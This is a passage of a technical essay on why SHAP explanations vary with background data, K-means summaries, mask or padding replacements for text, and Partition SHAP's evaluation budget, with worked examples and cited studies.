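Another test supports this. It put every training row into the background, so the background could no longer vary. The disagreement on Diabetes then rounded to zero, but on German Credit the neural networks still had a different top three in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs. The remaining difference must come from the sampled coalitions or some other part of the calculation.

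### How many rows are enough

A background of 100 rows gives the same scores as 100 separate explanations, each with one row as the background, averaged together. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use this to put confidence intervals on SHAP scores. If $\phi_i(z_k)$ is the score of feature $i$ with row $z_k$ as the only background, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(z_k)$$

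The typical error of scores from a random background of $K$ rows is therefore the spread of the single-row scores divided by $\sqrt{K}$. The error from sampling orderings follows the same square-root rule.

Hospital data follow this rule quite closely. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 31,442 intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital, and explained its predictions for another 13,476. They used Deep SHAP, which compares the network's internal activity for the patient with its activity for the background rows and passes the differences back to the inputs, without sampling coalitions. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows.

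The variance of the scores, summed over all 21 variables, was about 13 times smaller with 1,000 rows than with 100, whereas the rule predicts 10 times. The variance fell nearly 14-fold for age and about fivefold for heart rate.

Rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total importance over all patients, split each ranking into quarters, and measured how much the matching quarters of different rankings overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap rose from 0.868 with 100 rows to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter measure, which counts neighbouring variables that appear in the same order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. These rankings combine results from thousands of patients, and the ranking for a single patient probably varies more.

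The ranking was least stable in the middle. With 100 rows, the overlap was 0.903 in the top quarter, 0.787 in the second, 0.832 in the third and 0.950 in the bottom. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the rest. But part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by moving down, while it can leave the second quarter in either direction.

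On Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed less often with more rows, but still varied. Hwang and colleagues found that, with the FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% at 100 rows to 19% at 1,600. By the square-root rule, the error in the scores should have fallen to a quarter of its initial size over the same range.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as computing time allows, up to the whole training set. Computing time grows in proportion to the background's size, because each coalition needs one model run per background row. With 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows, each person requires about 102,400 runs. Hwang and colleagues needed roughly 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers once, or just under 10 seconds each. At that speed, 1,600 rows would take about two and a half minutes per borrower, and all 36,000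 training rows about an hour. This is impractical for a whole loan portfolio but feasible for one disputed refusal.

### A noisy background and a different background

The table in the first section lists the background sample among the settings that affect the target, because every set of 100 rows defines its own value function and has its own exact scores. But someone who draws 100 training rows at random normally wants to compare the applicant with the whole training set. The scores computed from those rows estimate that comparison, and a different seed gives another estimate of it. Taking the rows from a different population changes the comparison itself.

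An example in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows both effects. The model adds up its four inputs, which here are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of zeros, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 background rows of random numbers between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93.

For this model, a score is the input minus the average background value. That average is 5 for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the exact scores for the whole population would be −4, −3, −2 and −1. The last input's score changes from +4 to −1 because the target is different, and the remaining gap between −1 and −0.93 is sampling noise, which more rows would reduce. Changing the target also reverses the order of importance, because the input 4 has the largest score against zeros but the smallest in absolute value against the random rows.

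### K-means backgrounds repeat well but can miss the target

The SHAP library can also summarise the training data instead of sampling it. K-means clustering groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. SHAP can use 100 of these centres as the background, weighting each by the size of its group. The centres hardly change between runs, so the explanations stay nearly the same.

On Give Me Some Credit, these steady explanations were often far from the result with the full training set. Hwang and colleagues found that, for the decision tree, the K-means and full-background explanations had different top three features in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 6% for random backgrounds of the same size and 16% for compress-then-explain, which chooses a representative subset of real rows. Across the five models, the K-means figures ranged from 78% to 90%.

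The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because, for some of the neural networks, the full-background run did not produce the same model output as the sampled runs. Part of the distance for those networks may therefore be unrelated to the background.

A cluster centre preserves the average of a group but not its spread. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that Shapley values can depend on a feature's variance as well as its mean. Suppose half the borrowers have a debt score of 0 and half have 10, and a model outputs 1 for scores above 6 and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5. A single centre for all the borrowers would lie at 5, which the software rounds to a value that occurs in the data, either 0 or 10. The average output then becomes 0 or 1. A decision tree consists entirely of such thresholds. For a model that only adds up its inputs,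 only the average of each column matters, and K-means preserves that average except for rounding.

K-means sometimes works well. Geada and colleagues explained a house price predicted by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The scores were very similar whether the background was 100 K-means centres, random samples or all 16,512 training rows. To check whether K-means works in their own case, a user has to compute at least a few explanations with the full background. Repeating the K-means run would give the same scores whether or not they were close to the full-background scores.

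### "not bad film" among glowing reviews

In the first section, the probabilities of a positive verdict for "not bad film" gave exact scores of +0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Now suppose the software fills the gaps with words from glowing reviews. When no original words are kept, the text becomes a glowing review and the classifier outputs 0.9. As before, "film" makes no difference.

| Tokens kept | Output with the first value function | Output with glowing reviews |
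|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding "not" to a glowing review lowers the output by 0.8, from 0.9 to 0.1. If "bad" is already there, adding "not" raises the output by 0.5. Each case covers half the orderings, so the score of "not" is $(−0.8 + 0.5)/2 = −0.15$. Adding "bad" first changes the output by −0.6, and adding it after "not" changes it by +0.7, so its score is the average, +0.05.

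The sentence and the classifier are the same as before, but "not" has changed from red to blue and "bad" from blank to faint red. Neither result contains any sampling error. The first set of scores explains why the text gets 0.8 rather than the 0.5 that an empty text gets, and the second explains why it gets 0.8 rather than the 0.9 that a glowing review gets.

With the same numbers, a small random background can change the sign of a score. Suppose the training set is half glowing reviews and half texts that give the first set of outputs. With the full set as background, the scores are the averages of the two results: +0.075 for "not" and +0.025 for "bad". In about 17% of draws, a background of ten random texts contains seven or more glowing reviews, which is enough to make the score of "not" negative. With 100 texts, it takes at least 67 glowing reviews, which happens less than once in 2,000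 draws. Using more texts makes the colour of "not" reliable for this mixed training set, but it doesn't help decide whether a mixed set was the right comparison.

### Compared with what?

Several researchers regard this dependence on the background as a strength. They see a SHAP score as explaining why the model gave one output rather than another, and the background determines the output used for comparison. Merrick and Taly propose choosing the question first, then computing the scores that answer it. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, also hold that the question should determine the background. On this view, two conflicting explanations may both be right, because they compare the input with different backgrounds.

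This fits how people explain events to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a review of the social sciences with a main finding that human explanations are contrastive. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) largely assumes that anyone who asks about a prediction has a different outcome in mind.

An invented hiring rule from Merrick and Taly shows how much the scores depend on the background. The model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, with this pool as the background, the exact scores are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If all four combinations of sex and lifting ability are equally common in the background, both features score 0.375.

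The 0.05 is correct as a comparison of this man with the other applicants, and it is small because nine in ten of them are also men. An auditor who reads it as a measure of how much the model relies on sex would be badly misled, because the rule rejects every woman.

Albini and colleagues illustrate how a refused applicant could be compared with the whole training set, people with the opposite recorded outcome, people with the opposite predicted outcome, or similar people whom the model accepts. One feature counts in the applicant's favour when the background is the whole training set, but is the main reason for the refusal when the background is similar accepted people. They prefer the last background for someone who wants to be accepted next time, and it did best on three public datasets by a measure they designed. Because the feature scores alone don't show whether the applicant should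 raise or lower a value, their method also gives the direction in which the accepted people differ from the applicant.

No background serves every purpose. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reviews several common kinds and concludes that none is more broadly applicable than the others. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), which studies clinical predictions, proposes balancing the classes in the background. With Give Me Some Credit, that would mean raising the share of borrowers who fell behind from 6.7% to 50%. The scores would then describe how someone differs from a group very unlike the bank's customers.

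The contrastive reading is a weaker defence of the explanations that applicants actually receive. The refused German applicant got two different lists because the software drew two random sets of 100 people, although both runs were meant to compare the applicant with the whole training set. The two sets are formally different comparison groups, but nobody wants to know how they compare with the particular people that a random seed selected.

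Differences in scores are easier to defend when someone has chosen the backgrounds deliberately, but the reader needs to know which comparison was made. Albini and colleagues say that interpreting the scores usefully requires access to the background. They also note that US credit rules require lenders to give the key factors behind automated refusals. A list of key factors has no obvious place for the comparison group, and "your savings" looks the same whether the lender compared the applicant with all borrowers or only with similar ones who got a loan.

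Fewer people will then notice that a choice was made. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that because there are so many ways to set up the calculation, the proof that Shapley values are unique is no longer a strong reason to trust one particular result. Two lenders could give different scores for the same refusal, and each could truthfully say that its scores are the only ones that satisfy the conditions Lundberg and Lee set out.

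### Text models that use background documents

Many text explanations need no background sample because they replace removed words with a mask or padding token. However, explanations of two kinds of text model commonly use one. The first kind represents each text as a row of word counts, with one column for every word in the vocabulary. Kernel SHAP can then fill in missing counts from other texts, just as it fills in a loan applicant's missing values from other applicants.

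SHAP can give a score to a word that isn't in the text. Suppose a simple model adds up word weights, "boring" has a weight of −2, and 8 of 100 background reviews contain the word once. A review without "boring" then gets a score of $−2 × (0 − 0.08) = +0.16$ for that word. Highlighting can't show this score because the word isn't there to colour, so the visible scores will not add up to the full difference from the base value. With another random background, the count might be 5 or 11, which would make the score +0.10 or +0.22.

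The second kind turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings and processes them in a neural network. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP work from inside the network and can compare these numbers with those of reference texts. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) tested SHAP on film-review sentences, using either zeros or reference texts for comparison. Both versions usually found the important words but could also include several irrelevant ones.

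Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tested the choice of reference text directly. They explained why three neural search models considered a document relevant to a query, using 50 difficult queries and the top three documents for each. They kept the query fixed and tried five reference documents:

- a document made up of unknown-word tokens
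- common words that say little about any topic
- words that are unlikely given the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from the bottom of those 1,000

For all three models, the words chosen with different references mostly overlapped by less than 50%. For example, the query "cult lifestyles" was paired with a news report on clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university. All five versions listed "cult" first. The next words were "followers", "black" and "fraternities" with the unknown-word reference, but "numbers", "english" and "college" with the document from the bottom of the results. Those two lists of ten words had only "cult" in common. The lists for the unknown-word reference and the random outside document shared seven words.

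Some of the references were random, so the differences may include sampling noise as well as the effect of changing the reference. Fernando and colleagues also looked for the best reference by checking which version recovered the words chosen by LIME, another explanation method. The best reference depended on the model. One reason is that the models handle unknown words differently. One represents them by zeros, another by an average of all embeddings, and the third removes them before processing.

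These search models are old, and the overlap could be higher or lower for a current classifier. Texts tend to have many features, which gives some reason to expect trouble with text in general. Hwang and colleagues also tested a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, closer to the length of a film review than to a loan application. They limited each explanation to ten features. With 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in 78% to 84%. With so many features, the software could run only a tiny fraction of the possible coalitions, so these figures again combine both sources of randomness.

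The habit of using 100 background rows has carried over to work on language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model that classifies film-review sentences, using 100 of the 47,144 training rows as the background. The rows are drawn with a fixed seed, which lets other researchers reproduce the scores exactly but doesn't make the sample more representative of the training data.

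## What is put in place of a missing word

Most explanations of current text classifiers use no background sample. The SHAP library hides words with a component called the text masker, which puts a fixed replacement in their place. According to SHAP's documentation, the masker returns only one altered text for each coalition, so SHAP does not average over several versions as it did over the 100 background rows in the loan example. The same coalition therefore gives the same altered text in every run, unless someone changes the replacement.

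By default, SHAP replaces a missing word with the mask token of the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. BERT has a mask token because its developers first trained it to guess hidden words, and the token marked the gaps. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) notes that GPT-2 has no mask token. For models without one, SHAP inserts an ellipsis. The default settings therefore produce different replacements for a BERT classifier and a GPT-2 classifier.

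When several words in a row are missing, another setting controls whether the masker inserts one replacement per token or a single replacement for the whole run. In the first section's example, hiding "like" and "this" in "I like this movie" lowered the output far more with two mask tokens than with a single ellipsis. That comparison changed both the symbol and the number of symbols, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

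### The texts that the classifier receives

A programmer's debugging log, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, records some of the altered texts from one SHAP calculation. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. In the table, □ stands for a mask token.

| Text received | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
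|---|---|---|
| What a great movie! if you have no taste. | 0.9998 | 8.78 |
| What a great movie! □ □ □ □ □ □ | 0.9998 | 8.45 |
| □ □ □ □ □ if you have no taste. | 0.046 | −3.03 |
| □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | 0.334 | −0.69 |

If we treat the two halves of the sentence as the only features, we can calculate their Shapley values from these four outputs. The first half raises the log-odds by 9.14 when it is added first and by 11.81 when it is added second, so its score is the average, 10.47. The second half gets −1.00. The word scores in the log add up to the same total for each half, so its numbers are consistent, but it is a personal log of an old version of the library and covers only one sentence.

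Other replacements would have given the classifier quite different texts. The next table shows the same sentence with "great" and "no" hidden in different ways. The random words and the language model's proposals are invented, and ◇ stands for a padding token.

| Replacement | Text received | What leaks or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | What a □ movie! if you have □ taste. | Shows where words are missing and how many |
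| Ellipsis | What a ... movie! if you have ... taste. | Can look like a pause or hesitation |
| Padding token | What a ◇ movie! if you have ◇ taste. | Puts a filler where the model has rarely seen one |
| Deletion | What a movie! if you have taste. | Shortens the text and moves later words forward |
| Blocked attention | The original text, with "great" and "no" unreadable | Keeps the positions, so the length of each gap still shows |
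| Random word | What a harbour movie! if you have seventeen taste. | Breaks the grammar and adds new meanings |
| Word from a language model | What a terrible movie! if you have any taste. | Reads naturally but makes a new claim |

**Padding** can have two different effects, depending on whether the model is set to ignore it. Padding tokens normally appear only at the end of a short text, and the model is set to ignore them. The example code in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* makes the model ignore every token with the number 0, which is BERT's number for padding, so a padding token in the middle of a sentence has the same effect as blocked attention. Without that code, the model processes the padding as a strange word. Two analyses that both use padding can therefore have different value functions.

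**Deletion** leaves no sign that anything is missing. Without "great", "What a great movie!" is still praise, and deleting "no" from "if you have no taste" turns an insult into a compliment. The change in meaning can be worse with numbers. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read tables as text, gives the example of "Age: 50" becoming "Age: 0" when a single token is deleted. Its method removes the whole field instead.

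A replacement can also change how the tokenizer splits the rest of the text, because SHAP's masker by default returns a string that the model has to tokenize again. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this effect in DNA sequences, replacing one letter at a time with the letter N. With 20 to 50 letters replaced, the number of tokens rose by 28% to 67% for the model DNABERT-2. The number did not change for HyenaDNA, which reads every letter separately. An ellipsis next to a fragment of a word could have a similar, though probably smaller, effect in ordinary text.

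**Blocked attention** avoids this problem because the text stays the same and the other tokens cannot attend to the hidden ones. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it to test explanations, since deletion would shift the tokens and require a new tokenization. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed commercial systems.

Hidden tokens can also affect the output because some classifiers average over all token positions, including the hidden ones, before classifying the text. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that one such model, NT50m, did not give all classes equal probabilities even when every token was hidden. The paper's method hides tokens by setting their vectors (the lists of numbers that represent them) to zero, and it had to apply the mask again just before the averaging.

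**Random words** bring back run-to-run variation, because a different seed inserts different words.

**Infilling**, in which a language model fills in the missing word, comes closest to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, the expected output given the features present. It can also credit one word with another word's effect. In "not bad film", the exact scores were +0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Suppose the language model correctly fills in a missing "not" 30% of the time when "bad" is present. The average output for "bad" without "not" then rises from 0.1 to 0.31. If the other outputs stay the same, "not" falls to +0.195 and "bad" rises to +0.105, so "bad" is now red because its presence makes the language model more likely to fill in "not".

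### How well classifiers cope with the gaps

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested which replacements produce texts that classifiers can still handle. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on each of two tasks, using different random seeds. The SST-2 task uses film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and SNLI uses sentence pairs whose logical relation the model has to judge.

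They then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, using five replacements: mask tokens, blocked attention, deletion, zero vectors and infilling by a language model. The choice of tokens to hide did not depend on the replacement, so they took a larger fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less like the classifier's training data.

Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best replacement by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa, and the gaps on SST-2 were in between. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on the same task. Infilling was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The comparison did not include padding, although it is common in work on Shapley values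 for text.

The result for infilling is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Hase and colleagues say in their paper's supplement that they hid ten different random sets of tokens in each text and took the majority prediction, but used only one set for infilling because it was more than ten times slower. A majority vote over ten versions should be more accurate than a single prediction.

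Accuracy is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity when the replacement is a real word. If the language model turns "What a great movie!" into "What a terrible movie!", a classifier that predicts "negative" is correct for the new text. The prediction still counts as an error because it is compared with the original text's label.

### Why an unfamiliar gap matters

Earlier critics warned that when a model's confidence drops, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the altered text caused the drop. Hase and colleagues think this argument is weak when applied to a single trained model. They argue that the cause of the change is clear, because the model received a different input and gave a different output.

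Their own objection is that people take highlighting to show what the model learned from its training data, but with mask tokens it can also reflect the model's random starting values and training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and then explains its predictions with mask tokens. Each explanation compares the output for the word with the output for a lone mask token. Because a lone mask token never appeared in the training data, its output depends largely on the starting values and settings, so they affect every score. Two classifiers trained on the same data, and equally accurate on real words, could then give different explanations.

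Hase and colleagues propose training classifiers on texts with hidden tokens. They added a second copy of each text to every training batch, with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden and the label unchanged. They tried this for BERT on SNLI with all the replacements except infilling, which required too much computation. Accuracy on texts with hidden tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The exception they mention is a 2.2-point difference between blocked attention and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens hidden. Models trained with blocked attention lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on ordinary texts across six datasets.

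Retraining works for a developer who knows in advance that the classifier will need explanations. It can't help someone who wants to explain a finished model, because it produces a different one. The retrained models had similar accuracy with each replacement, but SHAP may still highlight different words for them, because two replacements can lead to the same number of errors on different texts.

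### Text with every word hidden

A replacement that carries no information should leave the classifier undecided when it fills the whole text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) tested whether mask and padding tokens do this. The paper is about integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from an empty input to the real one. The method's inventors recommend choosing an empty input for which the model's output is near zero.

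| Model output with | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Only padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Mask tokens came much closer to zero in longer texts, but a single mask token was about as far from neutral as a single padding token. Sinha Roy and Kundu do not name the model or the scale of its outputs, so it is hard to say how general the result is. In the debugging log, DistilBERT's output for eleven mask tokens favoured "negative", with a probability of only 33% for "positive".

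For SHAP, the output for the empty text matters less than this comparison suggests. It affects a word's score only in the orderings where that word arrives first, which is one ordering in $n$ for a text of $n$ tokens. If the empty text's output rises by $\delta$ and every other output stays the same, all the scores fall by $\delta/n$:

$$\phi_i' = \phi_i - \frac{\delta}{n}$$

With 100 tokens, the difference between 0.07 and 1.12 would lower every score by about 0.01. Some faintly red words would turn blue, but the order from highest to lowest would not change.

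The effect is larger with few features. If the model had given a probability of exactly 50% with all eleven tokens of "What a great movie! if you have no taste." masked, the scores of the two halves would have been 10.13 and −1.35 instead of 10.47 and −1.00. A replacement can change the ranking of the words only if it changes the outputs for partly hidden texts, which a test on only mask or padding tokens doesn't measure.

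### Whether the highlighted words change

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the top-*k* overlap of SHAP scores between different replacements on the same texts, so the available evidence is indirect.

The most useful comparison uses Gradient SHAP, which calculates scores from the model's gradients. Enguehard ran it on three models and three sets of film reviews, with mask tokens and with padding tokens as the empty input. He then hid the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the prediction fell. A larger fall means that those tokens mattered more to the prediction.

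| Model | SST-2: mask / padding | IMDB: mask / padding | Rotten Tomatoes: mask / padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.303 / 0.191 | 0.289 / 0.117 | 0.237 / 0.147 |
| RoBERTa | 0.261 / 0.146 | 0.204 / 0.110 | 0.194 / 0.103 |
| BERT | 0.219 / 0.146 | 0.172 / 0.088 | 0.204 / 0.161 |

The fall was larger with mask tokens than with padding tokens in all nine cases. A change in the test itself can hardly explain this, because the results of a simpler gradient method that uses no empty input moved by less than 0.01 between the two sets of tests. Since the test depends on which tokens are in the top 20%, Gradient SHAP must often have picked different tokens depending on whether it used mask or padding tokens. We don't know how many differed, and Kernel SHAP or Partition SHAP could be more or less sensitive to this choice.

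In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) found smaller differences, but they changed the replacement at a different stage, when testing the explanations. Their method explains a language model's next-word predictions. To test an explanation, they kept only the highest-scored words of a sentence and measured how much the probability of the predicted word fell. They ran the test twice, once blocking attention to the other words and once replacing them with random tokens.

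For Mistral 7B, the two versions gave nearly the same results. For the much smaller GPT-2, the explanations looked slightly less faithful with random tokens. Amara and colleagues suggest that random tokens change the context and therefore the meaning of the words that remain. The explanation methods ranked in the same order either way.

The scores came from blocked attention in both versions, so the experiment shows that a ranking of methods can stay the same when the test changes, but not that SHAP would have highlighted the same words if the scores had been calculated with random tokens. The sentences were also short, at most 15 tokens. Amara and colleagues say they chose blocked attention for consistency with the SHAP library, but the library's documentation describes inserting a mask token or an ellipsis.

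### Is any replacement neutral?

Supporters of the mask token argue that training has made it a stand-in for any word. Enguehard reasons that it should ideally be equally close to every word, whereas the padding token is untrained and could lie near a word with a specific meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu also prefer the mask token, but they suspect that padding works badly because training does change the padding token. These explanations can't both be true of the same model, but either would make padding a risky choice.

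*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar. In its example, "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a □ hand". But a "green hand" is a beginner, so any replacement that removes the meaning of one word also changes the meaning of the other.

The claim that BERT is familiar with the mask token is only partly true. Its early training included mask tokens, but only in a small share of each text, and its later training as a classifier normally includes none. SHAP often hides half the words or more. The results of Hase and colleagues support the mask token as one of the better choices for BERT and RoBERTa, but they don't show that it is neutral.

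Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, recommend realistic replacements that fit the context. They warn that a model's outputs may be unreliable when deleted words or padding make the text unnatural. In their example, a language model is given a prompt that begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" and suggests hobbies for him. To help explain those suggestions, Captum can replace "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". It treats "Palm Coast" as one feature because replacing "Palm" alone would produce a city that doesn't exist in Florida.

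The altered sentences are natural, but the scores depend on which replacement words someone chose. With "doctor" as the replacement, the score of "lawyer" shows how the model treats lawyers compared with doctors. If the model associates golf with both professions, "lawyer" may get a score near zero for "playing golf", but it might score highly if the replacement were "plumber". This is the contrastive reading from the loan example, and it suits someone with a particular comparison in mind. In a film review, the right replacement for "great" is less obvious, since it could be "good", "average" or "terrible".

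Captum also lets users sample each replacement from a list, such as common first names, so the score is an average over many comparisons. The score then depends less on any single replacement, but opposite effects can cancel, as they did for "bad" in "not bad film".

Running the explanation with several replacements and reporting the results separately makes sense, because little is known about how much the replacements overlap. Three replacements take three times as many model runs as one, which is practical for a single disputed text. If "great" has the highest score with mask tokens, an ellipsis and blocked attention, its rank is unlikely to be due to the mask token alone. But all three leave a visible gap in the sentence, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen if the reviewer had written "decent" instead.

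## Word grouping and evaluation budget in SHAP's usual text explainer

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tested explanations of three classifiers that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They explained each text five times with the same settings. For two of the three, SHAP gave identical scores every time.

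The texts were 305 answers of 50 to 150 words, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. The researchers measured agreement between the five explanations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. Averaged over the three classifiers, SHAP scored 0.695, Anchor, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule, scored 0.160, and LIME scored 0.136. SHAP scored 1 for two of the classifiers, so its score for the third, DetectGPT, must have been about 0.085. DetectGPT compares a text with randomly rewritten versions, so its output for the same text can vary.

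Schoenegger and colleagues used Partition SHAP, the library's default method for text. It follows a fixed tree of word groups, and the same text always produces the same tree. Kernel SHAP instead draws random coalitions, which is why its two heatmaps of the restaurant review differed. LIME drew new randomly altered copies of the text in every run, but with a fixed seed it would also have scored 1 for the same two classifiers. A perfect score shows only that nothing random affected the result. The word scores still depend on the tree and on how far down it the software gets before its evaluation budget runs out.

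### From the whole text to single words

An older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the source file for the method, contains these steps:

1. Build the tree. Neighbouring tokens join into small groups, and small groups into larger ones, until one group covers the whole text.
2. Run the model on the full text and on the text with every token hidden. The difference is the credit for the whole text, which becomes the first entry in a queue.
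3. Take the group at the front of the queue and split it into its two halves. Run the model once with only the left half in place and once with only the right half.
4. Calculate two effects for each half, one with the other half absent and one with it present. Put each effect in the queue as a separate entry, with half the weight of the entry it came from.
5. Sort the queue so that the largest weighted effect comes first.
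6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until only single tokens are left or the budget runs out.
7. If a group still has undivided credit, share it equally among the group's tokens.

Suppose a group has the halves $L$ and $R$, and $C$ is the set of tokens outside the group that are currently in place. The credit for $L$ is then

$$\phi_L(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(C \cup L) - v(C)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(C \cup L \cup R) - v(C \cup R)\bigr]$$

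This is the Shapley formula for two players. Partition SHAP applies it again inside each half and averages the results over the sets $C$ that earlier splits produced.

*shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, the debugging log from the previous section, also records the tree for "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The code starts with the pairs "What a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". It then adds "taste" to "have no" and keeps merging groups until "What a great movie!" joins "if you have no taste." It builds the tree from the tokens alone, without running the classifier, which may be why it first pairs "no" with "have" rather than with "taste", although "no taste" is the more natural phrase.

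The log gives these scores for a positive verdict, on the log-odds scale:

| Group | Score of each token | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| What a | +1.22 | +2.44 |
| great movie | +3.89 | +7.79 |
| ! | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| if you have no taste. | −0.17 | −1.00 |

In this run, SHAP never split "if you have no taste." It divided the phrase's score of −1.00 equally among its six tokens, so "no" has the same score as the full stop. "Great" and "movie" also have equal scores, because SHAP stopped before separating them. The plot in the log joins tokens with the same score, which helps the reader see that −1.00 is the score of the whole phrase. In a list of top words, however, "movie" would appear to matter as much as "great".

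### How far 500 model runs go

In the older copy, the default budget is 500 model runs, including the two for the full and the empty text. In SHAP's current documentation, the budget can also be set to "auto", which the older copy treats as 500. SHAP's *Release notes* from December 2023 to May 2026 list no change to the default budget, the equal sharing of leftover credit, or the random number that breaks ties in the queue, so all three probably still apply.

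The number of runs needed to finish depends on the shape of the tree. In a balanced tree, every split divides a group into equal halves. After $d$ rounds of splitting there are $2^d$ groups. Each has to be split in $2^d$ different contexts, and each of these splits takes two runs. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $n$ is a power of two, the total is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{\log_2 n - 1} 2 \cdot 4^d = \frac{2(n^2 - 1)}{3}$$

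| Tokens | Runs to finish a balanced tree | Share covered by the default budget |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 170 | all |
| 32 | 682 | 73% |
| 64 | 2,730 | 18% |
| 128 | 10,922 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 43,690 | 1.1% |

These numbers are far smaller than the $2^n$ coalitions behind ordinary Shapley values. At the first section's assumed speed of a thousand runs a second, a 256-token review would take about 44 seconds. But the saving depends on how balanced the tree is. If every split removed only one token from the group, a 32-token text would need about 4.3 billion runs.

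Real trees are less balanced than the table assumes, and other details also increase the number of runs. BERT's tokenizer puts a marker at the start and end of each text. In the logged version, these markers take up the top two levels of the tree, although SHAP never hides them. The programmer noticed that SHAP ran the same altered text four times. By the tree's counting rule, the film review's eleven tokens need 122 runs without the markers and 494 with them.

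Even the most balanced tree for 50 tokens needs 1,834 runs. With a budget of 500, SHAP cannot have finished explaining any of the texts in the detector study. The five explanations of each text were identical because all five stopped at the same point.

An insufficient evaluation budget is harder to notice with Partition SHAP than with Kernel SHAP, where two seeds give visibly different heatmaps. Rerunning Partition SHAP with the same budget gives the same scores, so the user has to raise the budget and see whether they change.

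### Stopping early in "not bad film"

Suppose the tree for "not bad film" first joins "not" and "bad" and then adds "film". As in the first section, the model outputs 0.5 with neither "not" nor "bad", 0.4 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.8 with both. Adding "film" doesn't change the output.

SHAP first splits "not bad" from "film". Adding "not bad" raises the output by 0.3 with or without "film", so the phrase gets +0.3 and "film" gets 0. If the evaluation budget runs out before SHAP splits the phrase, "not" and "bad" get +0.15 each. If SHAP also splits the phrase, "not" gets +0.3 and "bad" gets 0, as in the exact calculation.

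| Budget | "not" | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
| 6 runs | +0.225 | +0.075 | 0 |
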